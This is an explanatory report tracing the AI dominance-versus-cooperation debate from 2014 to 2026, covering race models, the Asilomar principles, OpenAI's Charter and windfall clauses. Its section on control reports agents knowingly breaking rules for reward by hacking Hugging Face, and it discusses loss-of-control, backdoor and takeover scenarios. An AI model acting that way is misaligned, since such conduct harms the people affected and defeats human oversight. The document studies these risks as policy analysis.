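# How the debate over dominance and cooperation in AI changed, 2014 to 2026

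## The two strategies and the questions that divide them

Since the mid-2010s, people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become very powerful have disagreed about who should build it, how fast, and under whose rules. Some want one country, company or alliance to build very powerful AI first and stay ahead. Others want rivals to build it jointly, slowly or not at all. In 2014 this debate took place mostly in academic books. By November 2026 it was on the agenda for a meeting between the presidents of the United States and China.

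### Dominance, cooperation and restraint

In a dominance strategy, one state, company or coalition tries to reach very powerful AI before its rivals and keep the lead. In a cooperation strategy, rivals try to develop, govern or share it under joint rules or institutions. Restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing or forgoing the development of more capable AI. It is compatible with either strategy, because rivals can agree to slow down and a leader confident in its lead can slow down alone.

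What counts as "very powerful" varies by author. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) refers to systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts reflect these loose definitions. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, yet a few writers hold that AGI is already here. US officials in 2026 add to the confusion by using "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general,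 and the White House maintained that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The debate matters because of two possible outcomes. One is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The other is loss of control, in which no human group can correct or stop an advanced AI system. Amadori and colleagues also describe a slower route to loss of control, without a revolt, in which armies and firms hand over one decision after another because any that keep humans in charge fall behind their competitors.

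Dominance and cooperation are two ends of a range, and many proposals combine them. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to race ahead until it had clearly won, and only then to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for a regime that stops the technology from spreading. That October Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a related "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the lead, denies rivals the inputs needed for advanced AI and offers them benefits for joining on its terms. Both plans start with dominance and end with rules, so they depend on the leader still wanting the bargain once it no longer needs one.

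Rivals can also agree on limits while competing. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and that week the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Nine days before the meeting, he had said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These steps fall short of joint control of the technology. Bessent's reported remarks on the military pledge did not mention any way to check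 compliance, and at the same summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

A government may also change strategy partway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lays out four scenarios: an "off switch" followed by a halt, a US national project, a light-touch approach to regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten sabotage. It also discusses how to move away from the national project and the light-touch approach. A person can therefore support building an American lead now and a halt later without contradiction.

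### Three dividing questions

Where someone stands depends mostly on their answers to three questions: whether a lead in AI would be decisive, whether the leader could control what it built, and whether a rival would race regardless.

Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the case for a decisive lead from its proponents' writings. In this argument, AI systems become able to do most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on how good those systems are rather than on how many human experts a laboratory employs, so whoever has the best systems improves fastest. The leader uses the same systems for military purposes, such as missile defences that blunt nuclear retaliation or cyberattacks that disable it. Eventually it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programmes.

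A lead of the same length matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a follower moves along the same curve as the leader, six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures only illustrate the logic, but they explain how Aschenbrenner could think that a lead of months might be decisive.

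Sceptics dispute the later steps. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others cited by Rendall and colleagues note that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, or that espionage could erase a lead before anyone used it. Nobody can test these claims, because superintelligence does not exist. But the belief that it would make a disarming strike possible can do damage even if it is false, since a state that fears such a strike may act first in a crisis.

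Whether the leader could control its creation depends on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want. Because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, developers learn little about why a system behaves as it does. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing the August 2026 reports on how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the 2023 survey, 40% of researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. An incident with today's systems is weak evidence about superintelligence, and the survey measures only opinion. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking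 AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

Even perfect technical control would not settle who controls the AI. An engineer could plant a hidden backdoor, or a small group could use an obedient superintelligence to override courts and elections. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of such "snap coups", which is most serious for plans that justify a country's lead in AI on the grounds that it is a democracy.

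One question is whether a rival, nearly always taken to be China, would race regardless. Rendall and colleagues find no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public conduct to suggest a dash for superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work they draw on, says claims of such a dash come almost entirely from people and organisations tied to the United States. He adds that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies. There is some evidence on the other side. Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing had warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States. But an ordinary industrial policy could also involve large investment, so the investment alone does not show that China wants to reach superintelligence first.

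This question is awkward because the answer depends partly on what the other side does. China may not be racing now but may start if it concludes that the United States is, and the reverse is also true. Race framing, the description of AI development as a contest that one side wins and the other loses, can therefore help cause such a contest.

The table gives each main position's typical answers, though individual authors depart from them. The row on deterrence refers to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states will deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

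| Position | Would a lead be decisive? | Could the leader control what it built? | Would a rival race regardless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National lead | Yes, or too likely to risk coming second | Yes; a lead buys time for safety work | Yes |
| Democratic coalition's lead (entente) | Yes, and it gives the coalition something to bargain with | Probably, given that time | Yes, until it sees that it cannot win |
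| Joint development or international institutions | Perhaps, so no single state should hold it | More likely if rivals share safety research | No, if each can check on the others |
| Deterrence (MAIM) | Yes, so rivals would sabotage a bid for it | Unlikely in an all-out rush | Yes, unless it fears sabotage |
| Restraint | Worthless to a leader that loses control | Not with present methods | Not if both sides see the danger |

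People who agree on these questions can still favor different policies, because they differ over which outcome they fear most. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. They compared this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone who fears falling behind more than losing control can be quite pessimistic about control and still want to race. Conversely, Rendall and colleagues argue that it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if fears of it are probably unfounded, because the loss could be total.

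Restraint is risky too. If only careful developers observe a moratorium, less careful ones will take the lead, and Rendall and colleagues concede that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Advocates of racing have to weigh the opposite risk, shown in a formal model from 2013, that competition itself can lead developers to skimp on safety. The question of control is therefore tied to the question of rivalry, because the harder everyone races, the less likely it is that the winner can control what it has built.

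### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sort experts by what they predict, not by what they recommend. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect whoever builds superintelligence first to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect much the same pace of progress but think that humanity will lose control of the superintelligence and die out or fall permanently under its power. The replacement doctrine covers a looser group of views in which AI takes over many or most human jobs, bringing large gains and serious harms, while states and economies remain recognisable.

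Adherents of the dominance doctrine believe that a lead in AI can be decisive and that a superintelligence can be controlled. Adherents of the extinction doctrine believe it can't be controlled, so nobody would be left to benefit from the lead. The two groups largely agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could not be brought back under control, but they disagree about whether engineers will have a reliable method of control in time. Adherents of the replacement doctrine deny that any lead could be fully decisive.

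The scheme does not sort people by whether they think a rival would race regardless, which limits what anyone can infer from it. Of two people who both expect extinction by default, one may want a treaty because they think China would sign it, while the other wants the most careful laboratory to run a crash programme because they think China would not. People can also want to win without believing the dominance doctrine. A politician who regards AI as one more important industry can call for national leadership for ordinary economic and military reasons, and will see little need for the kind of international coordination that exists for nuclear weapons.

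Individuals fit the categories unevenly, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. They cite Amodei's essay on export controls for the dominance doctrine but place *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, with the replacement doctrine. They also report his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through human misuse. They quote Hendrycks and his co-authors for both dominance and extinction, so the taxonomy works better for arguments than for people. Amadori and colleagues also take a position themselves, ending the paper with a call for urgent international coordination.

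### Why public statements change

Several prominent figures have moved between these positions since 2014, or seem to have. People can change what they say in public because their beliefs, interests or audience have changed, and each cause tends to leave different evidence.

Someone who has changed their mind should say the same thing in private as in public. The change should follow evidence, such as a jump in what AI systems can do, and it may well leave the speaker worse off. When the speaker's interests have changed instead, the new position follows a new job, investor or competitor, and the recommended policy happens to help the speaker. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign dangers. They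 also allow that some of those who talk of a race probably believe in it. Someone who profits from a claim may still be sincere, and people often come to believe what it benefits them to say.

When only the audience has changed, people hold both the old view and the new one, and express one or the other depending on who is listening. Amadori and colleagues quote an Axios column of January 2025 on the outgoing Biden administration. Its senior officials talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the column reported that in private they were blunt that every move was meant to keep China from getting there first. Someone who heard the public statements one year and the private ones the next would have wrongly concluded that the officials had changed their minds.

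This report later uses these three possibilities to test the explanations people have offered: commercial pressure on the companies, the influence of the AI risk community, and the growth of the technology. The AI risk community is the researchers, funders and organisations that have worked on catastrophic risks from advanced AI since the 2000s.

### Timeline

The publication dates below follow the references in Rendall and colleagues. The September 2026 entry draws on Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the last entry draws on AsiaOne.

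- 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2020: Graham Allison publishes "The Clash of AI Superpowers".
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
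- October 2024: Dario Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI.
- 2025: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang publish *Superintelligence Strategy*; the White House publishes *Winning the Race*, its AI action plan.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".
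- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

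## Race avoidance and the common good principle, 2013 to 2017

Race avoidance gained ground before the other positions in this debate. Its supporters hold that AI developers should cooperate so that none of them has to cut corners on safety to keep up. Much of the theory comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Nick Bostrom directed. The paper models a contest between teams to build the first true AI, and assumes that this AI would be very powerful and could cause a disaster. Bostrom made a broader case for collaboration in *Superintelligence* (2014), and by 2017 many well-known AI researchers and executives had endorsed similar ideas.

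### The race model

The model has n teams. Each team has a capability, c, which is its ability to build AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. After that, the outcome depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

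Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 does not mind who builds AI as long as it goes well, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, although the slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses roughly that attitude.

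Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Because the safety scale always runs from 0 to 1, µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only a tenth of the full range of ability, which seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.1, dropping precautions can outweigh any advantage in skill. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. Real teams might reach this equilibrium gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

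### Two teams that know each other's strength

In the simplest case, two teams know both capabilities, which differ by D. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, and the follower has to decide whether to undercut it. If the leader picks safety s, the follower has to accept a safety level just below s − D to overtake, so winning is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower prefers to undercut when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently when s is greater than D/e. The highest safety the leader can choose without losing is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for teams with full information.

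If D = 0.2 and enmity e = 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.25 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. That level means a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, against 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for standing aside, so it would undercut. If the leader stays at 0.25, the follower would have to drop to 0.05 to win and would gain nothing, because standing aside is also worth 0.05. If enmity falls to 0.4 and skill stays the same, the leader can raise safety to 0.5, and if enmity falls to 0.2 it can be completely safe, because the follower minds losing less.

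With enmity still at 0.8, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.8 also raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 1. If two teams are exactly level, safety falls to 0 at any enmity above zero, because either team can win by being slightly less careful than the other. People who want one country to be far ahead can therefore find some support in the model, although its makers recommended building trust and merging projects. But the model can't show that trying to widen the gap is wise, because chance sets the capabilities and enmity stays fixed, whereas a real rival might respond by working harder or becoming more hostile.

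### How information changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed cases in which the teams know less. Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. Under no information, a team does not know even its own. They thought this last case was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources and knowledge they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed.

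For a team with no information, a small cut in safety has two effects. It raises the team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), so safety (s) falls as enmity (e) or the number of teams (n) rises.

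The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when µ = 1. Public information means every team knows every team's capability.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk throughout, and at this value of µ so do more teams. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues generalized that danger increases the more teams know about these capabilities, but their detailed results include an exception. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer when each knows both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. A team that knows it is far ahead has no need to take risks, whereas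 a team that knows only its own capability has to guard against a rival of unknown strength. When skill matters much more than risk-taking, this reverses, and the teams are safer if each knows only its own capability.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but this rule also has an exception. With private information, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

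Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. They also suggested favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Their advice on information was less straightforward, because secrecy about capabilities makes the race safer when enmity is high but also makes it harder to build the trust needed to reduce enmity.

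None of these percentages is a forecast, since nobody has measured µ or e for a real laboratory. The model also assumes that any team willing to go slower can make its AI completely safe. Anyone who thinks that no known method could control a superintelligence would reject that assumption, and with it the 0% in the table. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts pointed out that teams in the model do not adapt to one another over time, and that nobody rewards caution or punishes carelessness. Real developers could refuse to share knowledge with a reckless rival, or governments could agree to inspections, and such incentives could make a real race safer than the model suggests. Real developers can also underestimate the danger and skip precautions more often as a result, which could make the race more dangerous than the model suggests.

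Han and colleagues saw one difference between AI and the nuclear arms race. A developer of advanced AI is at risk from what it builds, while nuclear powers are generally not at direct risk from their own arsenals. This gives even a selfish developer some reason to be careful, which the model reflects by giving the winner, too, a payoff of 0 in a disaster. In *Racing to the precipice*, the version published in the journal *AI and Society*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) wrote that the results would point towards safer development if they held up in more realistic models.

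### Bostrom's case for collaboration

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom based a policy argument for collaboration on the same race dynamic. Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the argument in *Superintelligence 28* (2015), her notes for an online reading group on the book. Bostrom expected collaboration to increase investment in safety and the sharing of ideas about it. He also expected it to slow AI progress, which would leave more time to respond to problems. It would reduce the other damage that a conflict over the race might do, he thought, and spread the gains more equally.

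Bostrom thought equal shares might be easier to agree on than people expect, because extra resources matter less to someone who already has plenty. Suppose two groups each have one unit of resources, AI will bring the total to a million, and every doubling improves a group's life by the same amount. A guaranteed half is worth about 19 doublings, compared with an average of about 10 for an even chance of getting everything or staying at one unit. With these invented numbers, a group would have to be about 95% sure of winning before it preferred the gamble, even if the race carried no risk of disaster. But Bostrom noted that the benefits of extra wealth may diminish more slowly in future, for example if it can buy more time instead of entertainment people have no time to enjoy.

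Sharing also matters for safety. In the terms of the 2013 model, a believable promise to share lowers enmity because it makes a rival's success worth more to everyone else. OpenAI's Charter and the windfall clause were later attempts to make promises of this general kind. Under the windfall clause, a firm commits in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits.

Bostrom wanted the parties to make a commitment to share early. Before anyone knows who will lead, any party could lose, so a promise to share protects each of them even though it also requires each to give something up. Once there is a clear leader, most of the sacrifice falls on that party. But early on, few people think the matter important enough to negotiate over. Bostrom therefore proposed starting with a statement of purpose, the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence "only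 for the benefit of all of humanity" and in line with widely shared ethical ideals.

One participant in the reading group doubted that this would last, writing that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but a party that gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it with competitors or enemies. This is a serious problem for the argument about timing, because the promise is easy to make when nobody knows who will win, but the parties will no longer be uncertain when someone has to keep it. The participant proposed involving the parties in joint work so early that none of them could break away and cheat.

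A joint project would have its own problems. Bostrom thought an international one might need almost unachievable security, to the point of near-complete isolation from the world. Another participant, a software developer, argued that good software comes from small teams who know each other well, and that a big international effort would probably run late and produce buggy software. He suggested that one core team write the code while outside teams check it for flaws. Bostrom acknowledged that collaboration before advanced AI arrived might not lead to more collaboration afterwards. An all-out race could also end the rivalry by producing a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

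Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed a commentary to *Superintelligence 28*, agreed with much of the chapter but thought many of Bostrom's proposals depended on fast progress. A highly secretive international project makes less sense if AI development is slow and incremental, because people would have time to see who was ahead, correct mistakes and adjust the rules. Brundage also found "AI" too broad a category for this kind of planning, since the urgency and form of cooperation depend on which systems people are building.

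Brundage's other main objection was to the model's assumption that safety precautions lower a team's score. He suggested that safety might improve performance, at least in some kinds of AI. Customers may prefer ethical companies, and systems that work closely with people over long periods may have to be safe to be useful. If precautions raised a team's score, competition would push teams towards more safety, and the race to the bottom would disappear. This seems most plausible for faults that customers notice. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, since its makers could sell it for years without losing customers. A reader replied that planners should concentrate on cases where commercial incentives don't favour safety, since there is little need to intervene where they already do.

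Grace corrected Bostrom on how far a race would push safety down. He had described precautions as reducing performance and said that competition might cut them to a minimum. If precautions only reduced performance, she pointed out, nobody would take them even without a rival. But the winner has to live in the world that its AI produces. A team that takes no precautions is competing for a world worth nothing, and it would often do better to accept a smaller chance of winning a more valuable one. In many models, a race therefore leads to less safety than people would want, but not to none. The 2013 model fits her correction in most cases. Safety falls to zero only at the extremes, such as when the teams are exactly level or skill hardly matters.

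### The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, brought some of these ideas to a much wider group. It held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, and an open letter followed on 11 January. The signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, among them all three co-founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They included Bostrom and Armstrong, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, the businessman Elon Musk, Nvidia's chief executive Jen-Hsun Huang, and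 the physicist Stephen Hawking.

The signatories asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial, so that systems do what people want them to do. Musk backed the letter with a $10 million donation for research grants, announced four days later, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The letter contained nothing about races, joint projects or sharing the gains, so a laboratory could sign it and compete exactly as before. It is evidence that the signatories supported safety research, but not that they supported cooperation between rivals.

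Race avoidance appeared two years later, at a follow-up conference in Asilomar, California. The organisers collected existing views on how to manage AI and condensed them into a list. They revised the list after surveying participants before the meeting, and again after small-group discussions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

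Several of these, as the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives them, bear directly on the choice between dominance and cooperation:

- **Race avoidance:** teams that build AI should work together so that none of them skimps on safety standards.
- **Shared benefit and shared prosperity:** AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible, and its economic gains should go to all of humanity.
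- **Common good:** developers should build superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that many people share, and it should benefit everyone, not just "one state or organization".

The common good principle is close to Bostrom's wording but adds a clause that rules out building superintelligence for a single state or organisation. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported early on that more than 800 people had signed the principles, including Musk, Hawking, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The institute later counted 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others among the signatories.

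The principles committed their signatories to very little. They set no safety standard, included no inspections or penalties, and did not call for anyone to slow down, merge with a competitor or hand over profits. The only principle with "arms race" in its title concerned lethal autonomous weapons, so the race to build more general AI came under a call for teams to cooperate on safety. Even the common good principle was compatible with a dominance strategy, because it restricted whom superintelligence should benefit but not who may build it. A government that wanted to build it first could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was acting for everyone.

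Despite the high level of agreement, supporters of the principles had different concerns and reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, accepted the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the limits of AI, but he disliked the hint that superhuman AI might come soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Bengio supported shared prosperity partly because he thought fewer people in a more equal world would be willing to misuse the technology, a separate reason from avoiding a race between developers. A year after the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) still asked readers how to spread the benefits beyond the handful of people who develop the technology.

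Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, also collected doubts about race avoidance for the institute. Susan Craw, an AI professor, expected cooperation to be hard to police except through people accepting the principle. The philosopher Susan Schneider worried about countries and companies with a stake in secrecy. Musk, who had signed the principles, thought companies more or less had to race: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." The psychologist Joshua Greene reasoned that racing at the expense of safety only makes sense for someone who expects most of the benefits, which is another way of describing enmity in the 2013 model. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought a shared research culture had to come first, but he found the field short of cohesion because its researchers came from so many disciplines.

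The language of race avoidance kept spreading. In September 2017 the AI company GoodAI published a post, *Avoiding the Precipice*, which described extreme competition as already real and affecting where researchers worked. Some critics later argued that such warnings helped spread the race thinking they were supposed to prevent.

### Why cooperation looked cheap

For most of this period, nobody had a lead in very powerful AI to give up. DeepMind and other laboratories had impressive results in particular tasks, but it was unclear which approach, if any, would lead to AGI. Armstrong and colleagues had treated this ignorance as a feature of the field, and Bostrom had treated it as the reason to make promises early. A company that promised to share the benefits of superintelligence did not yet have those benefits and might never have them.

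The technology also seemed far off. Surveys from these years found that most machine learning researchers gave human-level AI a better-than-even chance of arriving only by about 2050 or 2060. A distant date makes a promise easier to make, since the person who signs it may have retired before the company has to keep it. It also removes the pressure to settle difficult questions, such as who checks compliance and what happens to a team that cheats.

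Governments were mostly absent from the discussion. None of the prominent signatories named in 2015 was a minister, legislator or diplomat, and none gave a Chinese institution as an affiliation. The Obama White House had issued reports and recommendations on AI in its last months, but according to GeekWire, it was unclear in early 2017 how many of them Donald Trump would adopt. The people discussing cooperation were therefore largely researchers and executives who already knew each other, and they could leave military rivalry and how to verify treaties for later. In August 2017, Conn noted that the Partnership on AI, where companies had begun to discuss such dangers together, consisted mainly of Western organisations, while companies in China and elsewhere were trying to catch up with, and perhaps beat, those in the United States and Europe.

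## Promises to yield and to share the gains, and what became of them

Under the Asilomar principles, each signatory could decide what cooperation required. Over the next few years, some people tried to turn the common good principle into commitments that could bind developers. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, promised to stop competing under certain conditions and later limited what its investors could earn. Researchers at Oxford designed a contract under which a firm would give away part of any enormous profit.

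### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said it would consider its mission fulfilled even if it only helped others build such systems safely. Because its leaders worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". As an example of when this would apply, it gave the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

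In the 2013 race model, a team that sincerely promised to yield to careful rivals would have near-zero enmity towards them, and so no reason to cut corners to beat them. But OpenAI's promise did not cover careless rivals, so the company would be free to keep racing if a reckless project were ahead, which is when a race is most dangerous.

OpenAI promised in its Charter to give up the lead if necessary, but it named no outside judge and left the details to "case-by-case agreements". Its own leaders would therefore decide whether another project shared their values, took safety seriously and had better-than-even odds of reaching AGI. They would have an interest in answering no, and could do so honestly, because experts disagree widely about how close AGI is and a rival would probably keep its best systems secret. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds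 that safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

### How a windfall clause would work

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that a firm could keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and distribute anything above that to all of humanity. He thought this "windfall clause" would cost a firm almost nothing to adopt, because any given firm was very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

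In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues turned the suggestion into a draft scheme, and a longer report followed in 2020. A firm would sign the clause before it had any serious prospect of a windfall. Its payments would work like income tax, with higher rates on higher bands of profit. The bands depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so inflation and ordinary growth would not trigger the clause by themselves.

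| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). It gives away a total of $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

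The legal argument depends on companies signing early, because courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. American company directors must act in the company's interests, but under the business judgment rule courts seldom second-guess them, and courts have allowed donations on the theory that they benefit the company. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of the windfall in their example and put the expected cost of the pledge at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (Discounting at their stated 10% a year gives about $1 billion, which is still affordable for a large technology company.) They compared the pledge to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them.

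By the same reasoning, the case for making the promise weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance were 50% instead of 1%, the expected cost would be fifty times as high, and shareholders would have much better grounds to object. Firms would therefore have to make the promise while few people thought it mattered. Bostrom's plan for early agreement had the same difficulty.

Enforcement is harder still, because a firm might use accounting tricks to shrink its reported profit, exploit a loophole in the contract or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some of this, but that the clause alone probably could not stop a firm from deliberately breaking its word. They also left open who would distribute the money. They agreed with critics that taxing the windfall might well be better, but argued that a clause needs only one firm's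 consent and can send money abroad.

### Whether sharing would slow a race

A windfall clause reduces the prize for winning, so in principle it could lower enmity, like the promise to share that Bostrom wanted. But the draft schedule would reduce the prize only slightly. The firm in the example keeps more than 90% of its profit, and even a firm whose profit equalled the entire output of the world would keep about 53%. O'Keefe and colleagues intended this, because they wanted signatories always to gain by earning more and to remain competitive with firms that had not signed. They proposed the clause mainly to address lost jobs and inequality, and to promote social stability and better norms among developers. They mentioned rivalry between countries only briefly, hoping that sharing money across borders might reduce it. A pledge strict enough to make winning unattractive would slow a race more,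 but few firms would sign it.

A company's contract also does not bind governments. A state that wants advanced AI for military reasons will not slow down because a firm has agreed to give away money, and it could take over the firm or its technology. O'Keefe later addressed states directly in "Chips for Peace" (2024).

Sharing profits also leaves power with the firm, which could give away half its profits and still decide who may use its systems and for what. If its lead amounted to a decisive strategic advantage, the recipients could not force it to keep paying, so a rival government might reasonably decline the money and try to catch up.

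### OpenAI's profit cap

No large AI developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in March 2019, when it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit (OpenAI 2019). It had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and could not raise them under its existing structure. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own everything above investors' and employees' caps. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which Altman said in 2021 were down to single-digit multiples, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

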